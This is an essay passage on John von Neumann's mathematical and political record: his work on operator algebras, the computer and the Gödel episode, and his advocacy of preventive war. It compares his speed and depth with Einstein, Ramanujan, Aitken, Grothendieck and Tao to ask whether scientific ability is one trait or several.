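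The theory's strangest result was a new kind of dimension. In ordinary geometry, a line has dimension 1, a plane has dimension 2, and nothing has a dimension in between. Von Neumann saw that these dimensions are whole numbers because of the particular set of rotations that ordinary space allows. In some of his rings, one can keep halving any piece of the space without reaching a smallest piece. Dimension then varies continuously, so a subspace can have dimension 3/4. Halmos thought von Neumann might be remembered longest for this work. It is also the best evidence that he did more than tidy up other people's ideas, because no physicist or earlier mathematician had been asking for such spaces.

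### The bomb and the computer

During the war von Neumann worked on explosions and shock waves. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which conventional explosives around a ball of plutonium squeezed it until it could sustain a chain reaction. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was already experimenting with implosion at Los Alamos when von Neumann visited in 1943, so von Neumann was not the first to propose the method, although Halmos says that is what people most often mention him for. Von Neumann's contribution was to see how much more a faster and stronger squeeze could achieve, and he understood the mathematics of colliding shocks well enough to help design one.

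Credit for the modern computer is harder to divide. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, needed rewiring for each new problem. Ulam describes von Neumann's "great contribution" as the idea of a machine with fixed connections that could solve many kinds of problem by following coded instructions. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, from June 1945, set out such a design for the ENIAC's planned successor, which would keep its instructions and data in the same memory.

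Ulam wrote as a close friend, and he left out the two engineers who built the ENIAC, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. They were already thinking about a successor when von Neumann joined the project as a consultant in 1944, and they maintained that in the report he had written up ideas the whole group had discussed. Goldstine, the army's representative on the project, circulated it with only von Neumann's name on the cover. Circulating it also counted as publication, which ended the engineers' hopes of patenting the design. They resented this for the rest of their lives.

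The idea of keeping a computer's instructions in memory was probably not von Neumann's alone, and Ulam remarked that logicians might have found a universal machine obvious in principle. But von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* separated the computer's logic from its hardware by describing the machine in terms of idealised nerve cells instead of particular valves and circuits. Engineers elsewhere could then build their own versions from his description. This approach was typical of von Neumann, who had earlier separated the mathematics of quantum theory from its physical interpretation.

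### Other people's openings

Many of von Neumann's best results began with someone else's new discovery. Ulam thought his awareness of other mathematicians' results, and of how they could be used, was astonishing. In 1933, for example, the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Haar found a way to assign sizes to sets in a very general class of mathematical structures. Von Neumann saw the paper before publication and realised he could use it to solve an important case of the fifth problem on Hilbert's 1900 list. His solution appeared directly after Haar's paper in the same issue of the journal. Other mathematicians took almost twenty more years to complete the problem.

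This talent did not always bring him the main prize. In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed that one could describe the motion of a mechanical system with operators on a Hilbert space. That was von Neumann's own territory, and he soon used it to prove the first rigorous *ergodic theorem*. Such theorems concern the average of some quantity as a system moves from state to state. If $T$ moves the system forward one step and $f$ is the quantity, the average after $N$ steps from a starting state $x$ is

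$$A_N(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}f(T^n x).$$

Von Neumann proved that the typical gap between $A_N$ and its limit, averaged over all starting states, shrinks to zero. This still allows the average from any particular starting state to stray from the limit now and then. The American mathematician George Birkhoff, who knew of von Neumann's result, then proved that the average settles down for almost every individual starting state. This result is stronger and closer to what a physicist watching one system wants to know. Birkhoff's paper appeared in 1931 and von Neumann's in 1932, but Halmos says everyone now accepts that von Neumann's theorem came first and inspired Birkhoff's. Nathanson, however, calls Birkhoff's theorem the more fundamental of the two.

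A more painful case involved the foundations of mathematics, where von Neumann had worked for years. Hilbert wanted to prove, by simple and unquestionable methods, that mathematics contains no contradictions. Von Neumann found a gap in an earlier attempt, proved the result for a limited part of mathematics, and conjectured that the same method would work for all of analysis (the theory behind calculus). Kurt Gödel, an Austrian logician two years younger than von Neumann, showed why this conjecture was wrong.

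*Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel* (Formica, 2011) reconstructs what happened. On 5 September 1930 von Neumann gave a talk about Hilbert's programme at a conference in Königsberg. Two days later, in a discussion there, Gödel announced that the formal system of classical mathematics, if consistent, contains true statements that it cannot prove. Nobody paid much attention except von Neumann, who spoke to him in private. The logician Franzén also thinks von Neumann was the only person there who understood the proof at once. On 20 November von Neumann wrote to Gödel that he had used Gödel's methods to prove the remarkable result that mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, which is now known as Gödel's *second incompleteness theorem*.

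The second theorem follows from the first in a few steps. Gödel had constructed a statement $A$ that amounts to "nobody can prove $A$ in this system". If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of $A$. Let $W$ be the statement that the system is consistent. Then $W$ implies $A$, and one can prove this inside the system itself. So if a consistent system could prove $W$, it could also prove $A$, which is impossible. It therefore cannot prove $W$.

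Gödel replied that he already had the result and had submitted a paper containing it. Von Neumann conceded on 29 November, adding that he had proved the unprovability of $W$ by a different route. His proof has not survived. Formica conjectures that von Neumann noticed that $W$, like the examples Gödel had mentioned in Königsberg, states that every whole number has some property one can check by calculation.

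Gödel reached the second theorem before von Neumann, but not by much. Gödel's short notice stating the theorem reached the Vienna Academy of Sciences on 21 October, a month before von Neumann's letter. But the surviving typescript of the full paper suggests that Gödel added the section on the second theorem in a hurry after the letter arrived. In a draft of his reply, he claimed to have had the result for about three months, which would put it before the conference, though Franzén says he had not reached it by then.

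Von Neumann therefore needed less than eleven weeks to get from a brief announcement to one of the deepest theorems in logic. Few people could have done that. But he had known the problem for years without finding the first theorem, which required suspecting that Hilbert's programme would fail and looking for a way to prove it. He later said it was humiliating how easily his views about mathematical truth had changed during this episode, three times in succession.

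### The argument against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that each particle carries extra properties, *hidden variables*, that fix every result in advance. In his 1932 book, von Neumann argued that no such properties could be compatible with the theory. Many physicists treated the question as settled for about thirty years.

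The argument depends on one assumption about averages, and an electron's spin shows how. A measurement of spin along any direction gives one of two results, which we can write as +1 and −1. Let $X$ and $Z$ be the spins along two perpendicular directions, and $D$ the spin along the diagonal between them. In quantum mechanics $D=(X+Z)/\sqrt{2}$, and the averages over many measurements obey the same rule:

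$$\langle D\rangle=\frac{\langle X\rangle+\langle Z\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Von Neumann assumed that averages add up like this in every possible state, including states with hidden variables. But if hidden variables fix each result, each average is just the result itself. $X$ and $Z$ are each +1 or −1, so the right side can only be $\sqrt2$, 0 or $-\sqrt2$, while the left side must be +1 or −1. The two sides never agree, so under his assumption such states cannot exist.

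The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann objected to the assumption in 1935, and the Northern Irish physicist John Bell made much the same objection in a paper published in 1966. Measuring $D$ requires turning the magnet to a third angle, so it is a different experiment from measuring $X$ or $Z$. The averages over many electrons do add up, but the three predetermined results for a single electron don't have to, and Bell gave an explicit model of spin in which they don't. Hermann considered the proof circular, but Seevinck (2016) writes in *Challenging the gospel* that it already had a cult status and that her criticism "had no impact whatsoever".

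Most researchers now accept Bell's verdict, according to *von Neumann's Proof of the Impossibility of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (2021). But the philosophers of physics Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks argue that von Neumann knew the rule for sums was an assumption, and that he meant to prove only that no workable hidden-variable theory can represent physical quantities by operators on a Hilbert space, the way quantum mechanics does. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied that Bell and Hermann had understood him correctly. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) supports Bub and Dieks, and *Hidden Variables* (2024) also tries to rehabilitate the proof.

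Neither side in this dispute has found a mistake in von Neumann's algebra, but they disagree about what he thought it showed. Ulam's memoir, written eight years before Bell's paper appeared, gives some support to the generous reading. Ulam said that most physicists agreed with von Neumann, but added that a theory different from the existing formulations might still allow hidden variables. Either von Neumann mistook a feature of quantum averages for a law that every theory must obey, as Bell argued, or he made no error and physicists misread him for a generation, as his defenders argue. In both cases, his skill at deduction did not stop people from relying on a doubtful premise.

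### Preventive war

Von Neumann's political judgment is a harsher test of whether mathematical ability carries over to other subjects. By 1946, according to a passage that Nathanson quotes from Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography, he expected a devastating nuclear war soon. He favored a surprise attack on the Soviet Union before it could retaliate. In 1950 he reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark comes from the obituary in *Life*, which also printed some doubtful anecdotes. Halmos wrote more cautiously that von Neumann "appeared at times to advocate" preventive war. That quotation is not the only evidence for his general position, though, and Nathanson calls him a "super-hawk".

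Scott Alexander defends von Neumann in Astral Codex Ten. In the late 1940s no country had weapons that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so whoever attacked first would win. A player who follows the minimax principle assumes that the opponent will do whatever serves him best. He would therefore expect the Soviet Union to attack as soon as it had enough bombs, and conclude that the United States should attack before then. By this reasoning, the impatience of the 1950 remark is logical, since the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the year before. Von Neumann gave up the idea of attacking first once the Soviet Union could clearly retaliate, and turned to promoting deterrence.

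His motives were also serious. His daughter Marina believed he saw political freedom as fragile and the United States as its best hope. He had seen a communist regime take over Hungary when he was fifteen, and he later saw the Nazis destroy the German universities where he had worked.

But several premises of von Neumann's argument for preventive war were weak. The minimax theorem covers games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas a nuclear war could leave both sides worse off. The argument also treated a future Soviet attack as nearly certain. If a preventive war would have killed, say, a fifth as many people as the war he feared, it would have saved lives on average only if the chance of that later war was above one in five. Von Neumann could not get that probability from game theory. It depended on what Stalin and his successors wanted and feared, and he had no special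 knowledge of that.

Ulam, who discussed politics with von Neumann for years, found that his forecasts of the events leading to the Second World War, and of the war itself, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann wrongly expected an almost immediate catastrophe. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of the causes of historical events, possibly because he thought about them too much in terms of game theory. The same habit had helped him decide to move to Princeton around 1930. He worked out that German universities would offer about three professorships in the next three years, that about forty junior lecturers were hoping for one, and that politics would soon make intellectual work very difficult.

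Following his advice would have meant certain war to prevent one that never came. The world may have been lucky, though, so the absence of a nuclear war does not prove that he was wrong about the danger. His technological forecasts were also mixed. He expected computers to make weather prediction possible, and he helped carry out some of the first computer forecasts. He also expected people to control the climate, and suggested studying a plan to dye the polar ice caps so that they would reflect less sunlight and Iceland would become about as warm as Hawaii.

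Nothing in this record suggests that von Neumann was as far ahead of other well-informed people in politics as he was in mathematics. In mathematics he could check each step, and a wrong assumption usually produced a contradiction that he would notice, but he had no such check in politics.

### Was he a great mathematician?

Nathanson lists Hilbert, Poincaré, Gödel, Grothendieck and several others and asks whether von Neumann belongs with them. He does not answer directly, but he clearly has doubts. In his view, von Neumann wanted to become famous quickly, worked on fashionable topics, and then saw Gödel and Birkhoff prove the deeper theorems. The mathematician Mark Kac had called von Neumann one of the greatest of the century, but Nathanson warns that people exaggerate when they write about dead colleagues.

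He supports his doubts with a remark by Ulam. Ulam wrote that young mathematicians can either solve well-known problems, which brings quick recognition, or try to open up a new subject, which is riskier. He thought von Neumann chose the safer course in his early work, and felt confident enough to try to create a new discipline only near the end of his life. This was a general theory of automata (machines that process information or reproduce themselves), which von Neumann had only begun when he died.

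Ulam's description is probably too simple. Von Neumann's first paper on game theory dates from 1928, and in the same memoir Ulam calls that subject essentially von Neumann's creation. Operator algebras were also a new field, and von Neumann was in his early thirties when he and Murray began to publish on them. The description fits his work on set theory, ergodic theory and Hilbert's fifth problem much better.

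Dyson judged that von Neumann became "steadily less deep and steadily more important" as he moved from pure mathematics to physics, economics and engineering. Von Neumann may have partly agreed. When the National Academy of Sciences asked him in 1954 to name his most important contributions to science, he chose operator theory, the foundations of quantum mechanics and the ergodic theorem. He left out game theory and the computer, which Nathanson thinks may be his most significant achievement.

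If Dyson is right, the importance of a piece of work is different from its depth. Von Neumann could have more influence on computing than on logic without being any abler in computing. In logic he competed with Gödel, but in economics and engineering few people had his training, and methods fairly ordinary to a mathematician could change the subject. So it is risky to infer someone's ability from how much their work mattered. Judged on depth alone, von Neumann's work on operator algebras gives him a good claim to a place on Nathanson's list, though probably not at the top.

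### Ability, work and opportunity

Von Neumann also worked extremely hard. His wife Klara said his capacity for work was practically unlimited and that he wrote at night or at dawn. He then spent long days at the office. When Halmos wrote up their joint research in 12 typed pages, von Neumann crossed out half and returned 18. Halmos cut these to 16, von Neumann expanded them to 20, and after about four rounds the paper had reached 30. Von Neumann also cheerfully carried on with calculations that had become ugly, when many mathematicians would have started again with a simpler example.

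These habits are hard to separate from his ability. Someone who calculates quickly risks less time by continuing with an ugly calculation, and Halmos suspected that von Neumann often rebuilt known theories from scratch because this was quicker for him than looking them up. A slower person with the same stamina would have had to be more selective.

Von Neumann also had exceptional opportunities. He worked with Hilbert on quantum mechanics, saw Haar's theorem before it was published, and heard Gödel announce his incompleteness theorem. In 1930 Princeton offered him and Wigner visiting posts at about eight times what Wigner earned in Berlin, so much that Wigner assumed the telegram contained a mistake. From 1933 the Institute for Advanced Study paid von Neumann $10,000 a year, with no duty to teach. After the war, he had a reason to build computers because of military problems, and the government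 was willing to pay for them.

Von Neumann's achievements also depended on timing. Physicists needed a theory of operators for quantum mechanics when he was in his early twenties and had already mastered the necessary mathematics. Electronic computing became practical when he was about forty and urgently needed it for problems about shock waves. If he had been born twenty years earlier, he might have been an outstanding analyst little known outside mathematics.

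But other people had much the same opportunities. Dozens of gifted young mathematicians passed through Göttingen in the 1920s, everyone in the room at Königsberg heard Gödel, and the Institute's other professors had the same freedom. None of them produced work ranging from the ordinals to the computer. Opportunity probably explains much of what he worked on and how much it mattered, but it doesn't explain why he could contribute to all of it.

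Even von Neumann felt that mathematics had grown too large for any one person to master. In one of his last articles, he regretted that nobody could now have more than a passing knowledge of over a third of pure mathematics.

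## How other exceptional scientists differed

Eugene Wigner had known von Neumann since school. In a memoir he dictated in old age, excerpted in Goodreads' *The Recollections Of Eugene P. Wigner Quotes*, he says that none of the others he had known, including Planck, Heisenberg, Dirac and Einstein, was as quick and acute as von Neumann. He had often said this in front of them, and nobody disputed it. But he thought Einstein's understanding was deeper and his mind "both more penetrating and more original", and that von Neumann never produced anything as original as relativity.

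A longer excerpt in *Comparing the Greatest 20th-Century Geniuses* adds that Einstein was far slower than von Neumann at deriving mathematical identities, that his memory, at least after 1933, could be faulty, and that the details of physics hardly interested him.

Wigner had good opportunities to compare von Neumann and Einstein. He saw Einstein at the Berlin physics colloquia from 1920 on, according to notes of his 1979 talk *Einstein and the Unity of Theoretical Physics*, and later walked with him in Princeton. But he saw von Neumann's quickness directly, whereas he judged Einstein's depth mainly from the two theories of relativity, which Einstein had finished by the time Wigner was thirteen. Calling Einstein deep is partly a way of describing that achievement, so it can't also explain it. An explanation requires looking at how Einstein worked.

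### Eight years on one problem

In 1907 Einstein noticed that a person in free fall feels no weight. Someone in a small closed laboratory therefore cannot tell whether the room is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. This is the *equivalence principle*, and it implies that gravity bends light. If the room accelerates upwards, the floor rises while a ray of light crosses from wall to wall, so the ray seems to curve down. Gravity must have the same effect. In 1911 Einstein calculated how much the Sun would bend starlight, and got half the value that his finished theory later gave.

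To go further, Einstein needed a geometry he did not know, one in which space and time curve. In 1912 he asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who was now a mathematics professor in Zürich. Grossmann found the mathematics they needed in the work of Bernhard Riemann and two Italian geometers. Einstein's notebook from that winter contains equations very close to the right ones, but the two men rejected them, mainly because they wrongly thought the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

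In 1913 they published a different theory, whose equations held only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein then devised an argument that no acceptable theory could do better. With another friend, Michele Besso, he worked out what the theory implied for Mercury, whose orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law can explain. The theory accounted for only 18 of these, but Einstein kept it for two more years. In the autumn of 1915 he found that it also mishandled rotation, and he went back to the approach he had dropped. This time he obtained the 43 arcseconds, and he published the final equations on 25 November.

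Von Neumann, by contrast, got from Gödel's announcement to the second incompleteness theorem in less than eleven weeks. More mathematical skill might have saved Einstein some time. David Hilbert, a much stronger mathematician, reached equations closely related to Einstein's in the same month, only a few months after hearing him lecture on the subject. But Hilbert was joining a search that Einstein had begun in 1907. Einstein's main contributions were choosing the problem and persisting with it, and neither depended much on how fast he could derive an identity.

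### Results without proofs

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) lost his college scholarship in southern India because he worked on mathematics during every lecture, whatever the subject. In 1913, as a clerk at the port of Madras, he sent a letter full of theorems to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who described his reaction in Hardy (1940), *Ramanujan*. Hardy recognised a few of the results and managed to prove others with more trouble than he expected. Some continued fractions (fractions within fractions, without end) defeated him completely. One of them was

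$$\cfrac{1}{1+\cfrac{e^{-2\pi}}{1+\cfrac{e^{-4\pi}}{1+\cdots}}}=\left(\sqrt{\frac{5+\sqrt5}{2}}-\frac{\sqrt5+1}{2}\right)e^{2\pi/5}.$$

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides of Ramanujan's formula begin 0.9981, but that doesn't explain why the square root of 5 appears. Hardy decided that such formulas had to be true, because if they were not, nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

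Ramanujan's proofs are missing partly for ordinary reasons. The book that first inspired him was an exam tutor's summary of 6,165 theorems, with proofs that were often little more than cross-references, and his notebooks follow its style. He also discovered many results by studying numerical examples. One concerns partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The numbers 9, 14, 19 and 24 have 30, 135, 490 and 1,575. All five counts are multiples of 5, and Ramanujan saw from a table that this pattern, which is easy to see once pointed out, continues for every fifth number.

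This method failed him with the prime numbers. Near a large number $t$, roughly one number in $\log t$ is prime. Adding up these frequencies gives an estimate of how many primes there are below $x$, called $\operatorname{li}(x)$, and a series of corrections improves it:

$$R(x)=\operatorname{li}(x)-\tfrac12\operatorname{li}(x^{1/2})-\tfrac13\operatorname{li}(x^{1/3})-\tfrac15\operatorname{li}(x^{1/5})+\cdots$$

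Riemann had already used this series, but Hardy was sure that Ramanujan found it independently. Ramanujan claimed that his formulas gave the number of primes up to 100 million, generally with no error and in some cases with an error of 1 or 2. $R(x)$ is actually wrong by 97 at 100 million and by 228 at 90 million. That is a superb approximation when there are more than five million primes to count, but it is far less accurate than Ramanujan claimed. The only checks he quoted were for 50, 300 and 1,000, where the error is at most 0.2.

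The exact count of primes contains further terms, which come from the complex zeros of Riemann's zeta function. These terms oscillate, and the oscillations grow without limit. Ramanujan knew almost nothing about functions of complex numbers. Hardy called Ramanujan's theory of primes his one great failure and remarked that it was what the truth might be if those zeros did not exist.

Intuition about prime numbers can mislead even exceptional mathematicians. Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate $\operatorname{li}(x)$ switches infinitely often between exceeding the number of primes up to $x$ and falling below it. Carl Friedrich Gauss, among others, had thought it very likely that $\operatorname{li}(x)$ was always larger, and every count known at the time agreed.

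Hardy rated Ramanujan more highly for natural ability than for importance as a mathematician. According to a passage from Robert Kanigel's biography in Today in Science History's *Robert Kanigel Quotes*, Hardy informally scored natural mathematical ability, giving himself 25, Littlewood 30, Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* misleadingly presents these scores as a ranking of the world's great mathematicians. In 1940, Hardy wrote that the previous fifty years had produced a good many mathematicians more important than Ramanujan and, he supposed, greater. He estimated that about two thirds of the best work Ramanujan did in India repeated what Europeans already knew.

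Hardy also admitted that he could not be impartial about Ramanujan, whom he regarded as his own discovery. His scale has no unit, so a score of 100 does not mean four times the ability of a score of 25.

### Calculation as a craft

Ramanujan also had a famous memory for numbers. Hardy once visited him in hospital in taxi number 1729 and called the number dull. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways:

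$$1729=12^3+1^3=10^3+9^3.$$

Unlike most of the stories about von Neumann, this one comes from the other person in the conversation, Hardy. Ramanujan's immediate answer probably drew on earlier work rather than a search through the cubes on the spot. Hardy's lectures reproduce formulas Ramanujan had found for three cubes that add up to a fourth, and the equation for 1729 is of that type with one cube moved to the other side. Hardy also asked about fourth powers, where Ramanujan had no earlier work to draw on. Ramanujan thought for a moment, said that he knew no obvious example, and supposed that the first one must be very large. The smallest known was 635,318,657, which Euler had found in the eighteenth century.

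Psychologists have studied this kind of skill more closely in Alexander Aitken (1895–1967), a New Zealander who became professor of mathematics at Edinburgh. In 1962 the psychologist Ian Hunter published an account of his mental calculation. Asked for 4/47 as a decimal, Aitken was silent for four seconds and then spoke a digit about every three quarters of a second. He paused after 26 digits to discuss the problem, then continued to the 46th and said, correctly, that the sequence repeats from there.

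Aitken could explain much of what he did. When he was about thirteen, a teacher mentioned that the identity $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ makes squaring easier. To square 47, for example, one can add and subtract 3 to get 50 and 44, multiply those to get 2,200, and add 3² to get 2,209. Aitken went home and practised, and over the years he collected many such methods. To work out 1/851 as a decimal, he saw at once that 851 is 23 × 37. Since 1/37 is 0.027027…, he only had to divide that repeating decimal by 23, keeping remainders below 23 in his head rather than remainders below 851.

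His memory worked in a similar way. He learned a thousand decimals of pi by reciting them in groups of five to a steady rhythm, and called this a "reprehensibly useless feat" excusable only because it was so easy. After he began using a desk calculator in his twenties, he saw little point in multiplying large numbers mentally, and he believed his ability declined.

Hunter's study makes the speed of a great calculator much less mysterious. Someone who knows many number facts and chooses good methods has few steps to carry out. This does not explain everything, since Aitken's classmates heard the same remark about squaring and did not become prodigies. Aitken would almost certainly have beaten von Neumann at mental arithmetic, since von Neumann failed when he tried to multiply two five-digit numbers in his head. Aitken was also a good mathematician, and statisticians and numerical analysts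 still use methods named after him, but nobody ranks his research with von Neumann's.

### Slow workers and early starters

Alexander Grothendieck (1928–2014), who rebuilt algebraic geometry, seems to have had little interest in particular numbers. In a story mathematicians tell, someone asked him for an example of a specific prime number and he chose 57, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 19.

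Alexander Grothendieck did not think he was quick. In his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles*, written in the 1980s, he recalls arriving in Paris at twenty and meeting people much more brilliant than he was, who picked up new ideas as if playing while he plodded along like an ox. Most of them became distinguished mathematicians, but more than thirty years later he thought that none had changed mathematics very deeply. He credited his own success to a capacity for being alone. As a student in Montpellier, he had spent years working out a theory of length, area and volume by himself, then learned that Henri Lebesgue had done it at the start of the twentieth century.

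In his memoir, Grothendieck compares a hard problem to a nut, which can be cracked with a hammer and chisel or soaked until the shell softens and opens almost by itself. He preferred soaking, which in mathematics meant building a general theory until the original problem became a simple case. He did this with André Weil's 1949 conjectures, which describe how the number of solutions to an equation grows in larger and larger finite number systems. Grothendieck and his colleagues wrote thousands of pages of theory, and most of the conjectures followed from it, but the hardest did not. His student Pierre Deligne proved that one in the early 1970s by combining the new theory with an ingenious argument from elsewhere. The further conjectures on which Grothendieck had hoped to base a proof remain open.

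The people he called quicker were the best young mathematicians in France, so he was slow only by an extraordinary standard. Soon after the period he was describing, two professors gave him a list of fourteen unsolved problems, and he solved them all within months.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, was by contrast a child prodigy. Cook reports in *The Singular Mind of Terry Tao* that he was in an 11th-grade mathematics class at seven and that at ten he became the youngest person to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He won the Fields Medal at 31, and Wolpert quotes the citation's phrase "other-worldly ingenuity". Yet when Tao asked *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, his answer was an emphatic no (Tao, 2007).

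His argument is partly historical. Even Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture built on decades of other people's work. His argument is also partly economic. Suppose a leading mathematician could solve one problem in a month and another in two months, while a colleague would need a year for the first and three months for the second. The leader could solve both in three months. If the colleague takes the second problem, both are still solved within three months, and the leader has two months left for something else. There are far more interesting problems than leading mathematicians, so people with reasonable talent can make useful contributions.

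Tao also warns that talent can do harm, because someone who finds everything easy may never learn patience. He experienced this himself when he crammed for his general examination at Princeton. *Genius is not required for studying and doing math* (Muessig, 2015) quotes a *New York Times* profile in which Tao says he "very quickly got out of" his depth.

All this concerns who can do useful mathematics, and it is compatible with enormous differences between useful mathematicians and the best ones. Tao has sometimes gone further, remarking that an exceptional amount of intelligence has "almost no bearing" on mathematical success. A reader objects to this remark in *Terry Tao replies to my comment on his blog* (afiodorov, 2015). The objection seems right, because the students and colleagues on whom Tao bases his advice had already been severely selected for ability, and among such people other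 qualities will seem to matter more.

### Magicians and distant observers

Some people who knew several of these scientists thought they came in two kinds. Halmos divided heroes into those who are like everyone else "but very much more so" and those who seem to have an extra-human spark. Most people can run, he noted, and a few can run a mile in under four minutes, but nothing most people do compares with composing one of Bach's great fugues. He put von Neumann in the first group, because everybody thinks clearly some of the time and von Neumann did so nearly always. He contrasted von Neumann with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who "saw things deeply but intuitively".

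The mathematician Mark Kac made a similar distinction in his 1985 autobiography, *Enigmas of Chance*. He wrote that the rest of us could match an *ordinary genius* if we were many times better, and that once we understand what he did, we feel that we could have done it too. With a *magician*, we may understand the result perfectly and still have no idea how anybody thought of it. Kac considered the physicist Richard Feynman a magician, and Hans Bethe, who had wondered whether von Neumann belonged to a superior species, an ordinary genius.

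The difference matters for the reference-point argument because a machine that thought like von Neumann but a thousand times faster might also produce relativity if magicians only do more of what everyone does. If their minds work in another way, the machine might not produce it at any speed.

Both definitions depend on what an observer can follow, so the line may reflect the observer's distance from the work. We can test this by looking at what happened when people got closer. Feynman baffled most of his audience when he presented his way of calculating with diagrams in 1948. Within about a year, Freeman Dyson had derived the rules from standard theory, and physics students now learn them routinely. Ramanujan's closest observer was Hardy, who saw him almost every day for several years. Ramanujan's Indian biographers reported that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams, but Hardy rejected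 this. He described a shrewd and reasonable man you could drink tea and discuss politics with, and when he studied Ramanujan's mistaken theory of primes, he found a definite and ingenious train of reasoning behind it.

Hardy is partly to blame for the remaining mystery about how Ramanujan found his results. He wrote that Ramanujan would gladly have told him, but that he hardly asked because Ramanujan was showing him half a dozen new results almost every day.

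Training alone can create this kind of distance between two people, without any difference in the kind of brain they have, as a case involving Kac shows. In a 1939 lecture, he conjectured that the number of different prime factors of a large number follows a bell curve, but he lacked the number theory to prove it. The number theorist Paul Erdős was in the audience and realised before the lecture ended that he could supply the missing part. Erdős says in *Ramanujan and I* that he knew so little probability that he could not even have stated the conjecture. When they sat down together, neither completely understood what the other was doing, but they had the theorem within hours, with each contributing a piece that the other could not have produced.

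Distance does not explain everything, though, because mathematicians who knew Ramanujan or his work well still saw large differences in particular abilities. Erdős read Ramanujan's collected papers from the age of about eighteen, worked on the same problems for half a century and extended many of the results. He still declined to discuss Ramanujan's identities, because he "never was good at finding identities". Hardy, an expert on formulas of this sort, said that he had never met Ramanujan's equal. These look more like differences in degree, in abilities that few people develop at all, than like evidence of a separate kind of mind.

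Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applies the argument about distance to Einstein in *Einstein’s Superpowers* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He used to think of Einstein as somehow magical. He changed his mind when he read a book by the physicist Julian Barbour that sets out what Einstein knew when he began, including the earlier debates about whether motion has any meaning except relative to other matter. Against that background Einstein's steps seemed understandable, and Barbour could even point out where Einstein had failed to apply his own methods. (Yudkowsky originally attached a rousing message to Barbour that people could do the same if they looked at how Einstein did it. In 2013 he added a note that Barbour never said this.)

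Yudkowsky thinks people mistake Einstein's fame for a potential he must have had from birth. He believes many people have comparable intellects, and that Einstein would have been another brilliant man nobody remembers if he had chosen a less important problem, attacked it from the wrong angle or given up after a few years. Yudkowsky concedes that not everyone could be Einstein. He also says he wants to do important work himself and is tired of people asking for proof that he is destined to do it, which gives him a personal reason to favor this conclusion.

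The history of general relativity supports half of this. Every step Einstein took between 1907 and 1915 makes sense, including the wrong ones. But steps that make sense can still be very hard to find. The geometer William Thurston, in a short piece printed after Tao's article, observes that many mathematical ideas are hard to get but easy once you have them. Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and other physicists working on gravity at the time could read the same earlier work as Einstein, but they did not find the theory.

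A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised a better objection, that perhaps Einstein was clever enough to pick the right problem, see the value of persisting and recover from his wrong turns. If so, these things were part of his ability rather than separate from it. The essayist Paul Graham runs into the same difficulty in *Beyond Smart* (Graham, 2021). He argues that Einstein was special because he had important new ideas. Being very smart is necessary for having such ideas but not enough, and Graham suggests that obsessive interest and independence of mind supply some of the rest. But he admits that he would hesitate to call anyone smart who was not independent-minded, so the dispute is partly about what "smart" means.

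### Several ways to be smarter

These qualities don't always occur together in one person. By the best available accounts, Aitken was better than von Neumann at arithmetic, Ramanujan at finding formulas and Einstein at choosing a problem in physics, while Grothendieck built more general theories. Wigner told the Nuclear Museum's interviewer that the physicist Leo Szilard was one of the most imaginative people he had ever met. Some people have therefore been smarter than von Neumann, if that means better at one important part of scientific thinking, but none of these cases shows someone who was better at every part.

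A machine could also surpass von Neumann in some of these abilities but not others, so anyone who makes a claim about superhuman research ability has to specify which abilities would improve and whether the others would improve too.

Even when two abilities usually go together, the person who is best at one is rarely the best at the other, so the differences among these scientists don't show that great depth requires slowness or that great speed rules out originality. Suppose that two abilities each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always match. People who stand 4 SD above average in the first will average only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 SD above average in the second, and about one in 44 of them will reach 4 SD in both. The number 0.6 is invented, but the effect appears with any correlation short of 1. A mind that combined Einstein's judgment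 with von Neumann's speed might therefore be very rare but not impossible.

Choosing only famous scientists also biases the comparison. A slow mathematician can become famous by being as original as Grothendieck, and an unoriginal one might by being extremely quick, but one who is neither original nor quick rarely does. Slowness will therefore seem to go with originality among famous people, even if the two are unrelated in the general population. These five cases were picked because they differ, so they can show that a person may be much stronger in one ability than in another, but not how often this happens.

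Ramanujan was almost overlooked. In December 1912 M. J. M. Hill, a professor in London, looked at some of his results, including the statement that 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12. Taken literally this is absurd, but it is correct under a certain way of assigning values to infinite sums. Hill thought Ramanujan had some ability but had "got on the wrong lines". According to Bollobás, in *The man who taught infinity*, Ramanujan wrote directly to two other mathematicians before Hardy, and both took him for a crank. Von Neumann, a banker's son with private tutors, was not at risk of being overlooked in this way. We know only of people whom somebody found, taught and wrote about, so the ablest scientists on record may not be the ablest people who have lived.

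## Ability tests and later achievement

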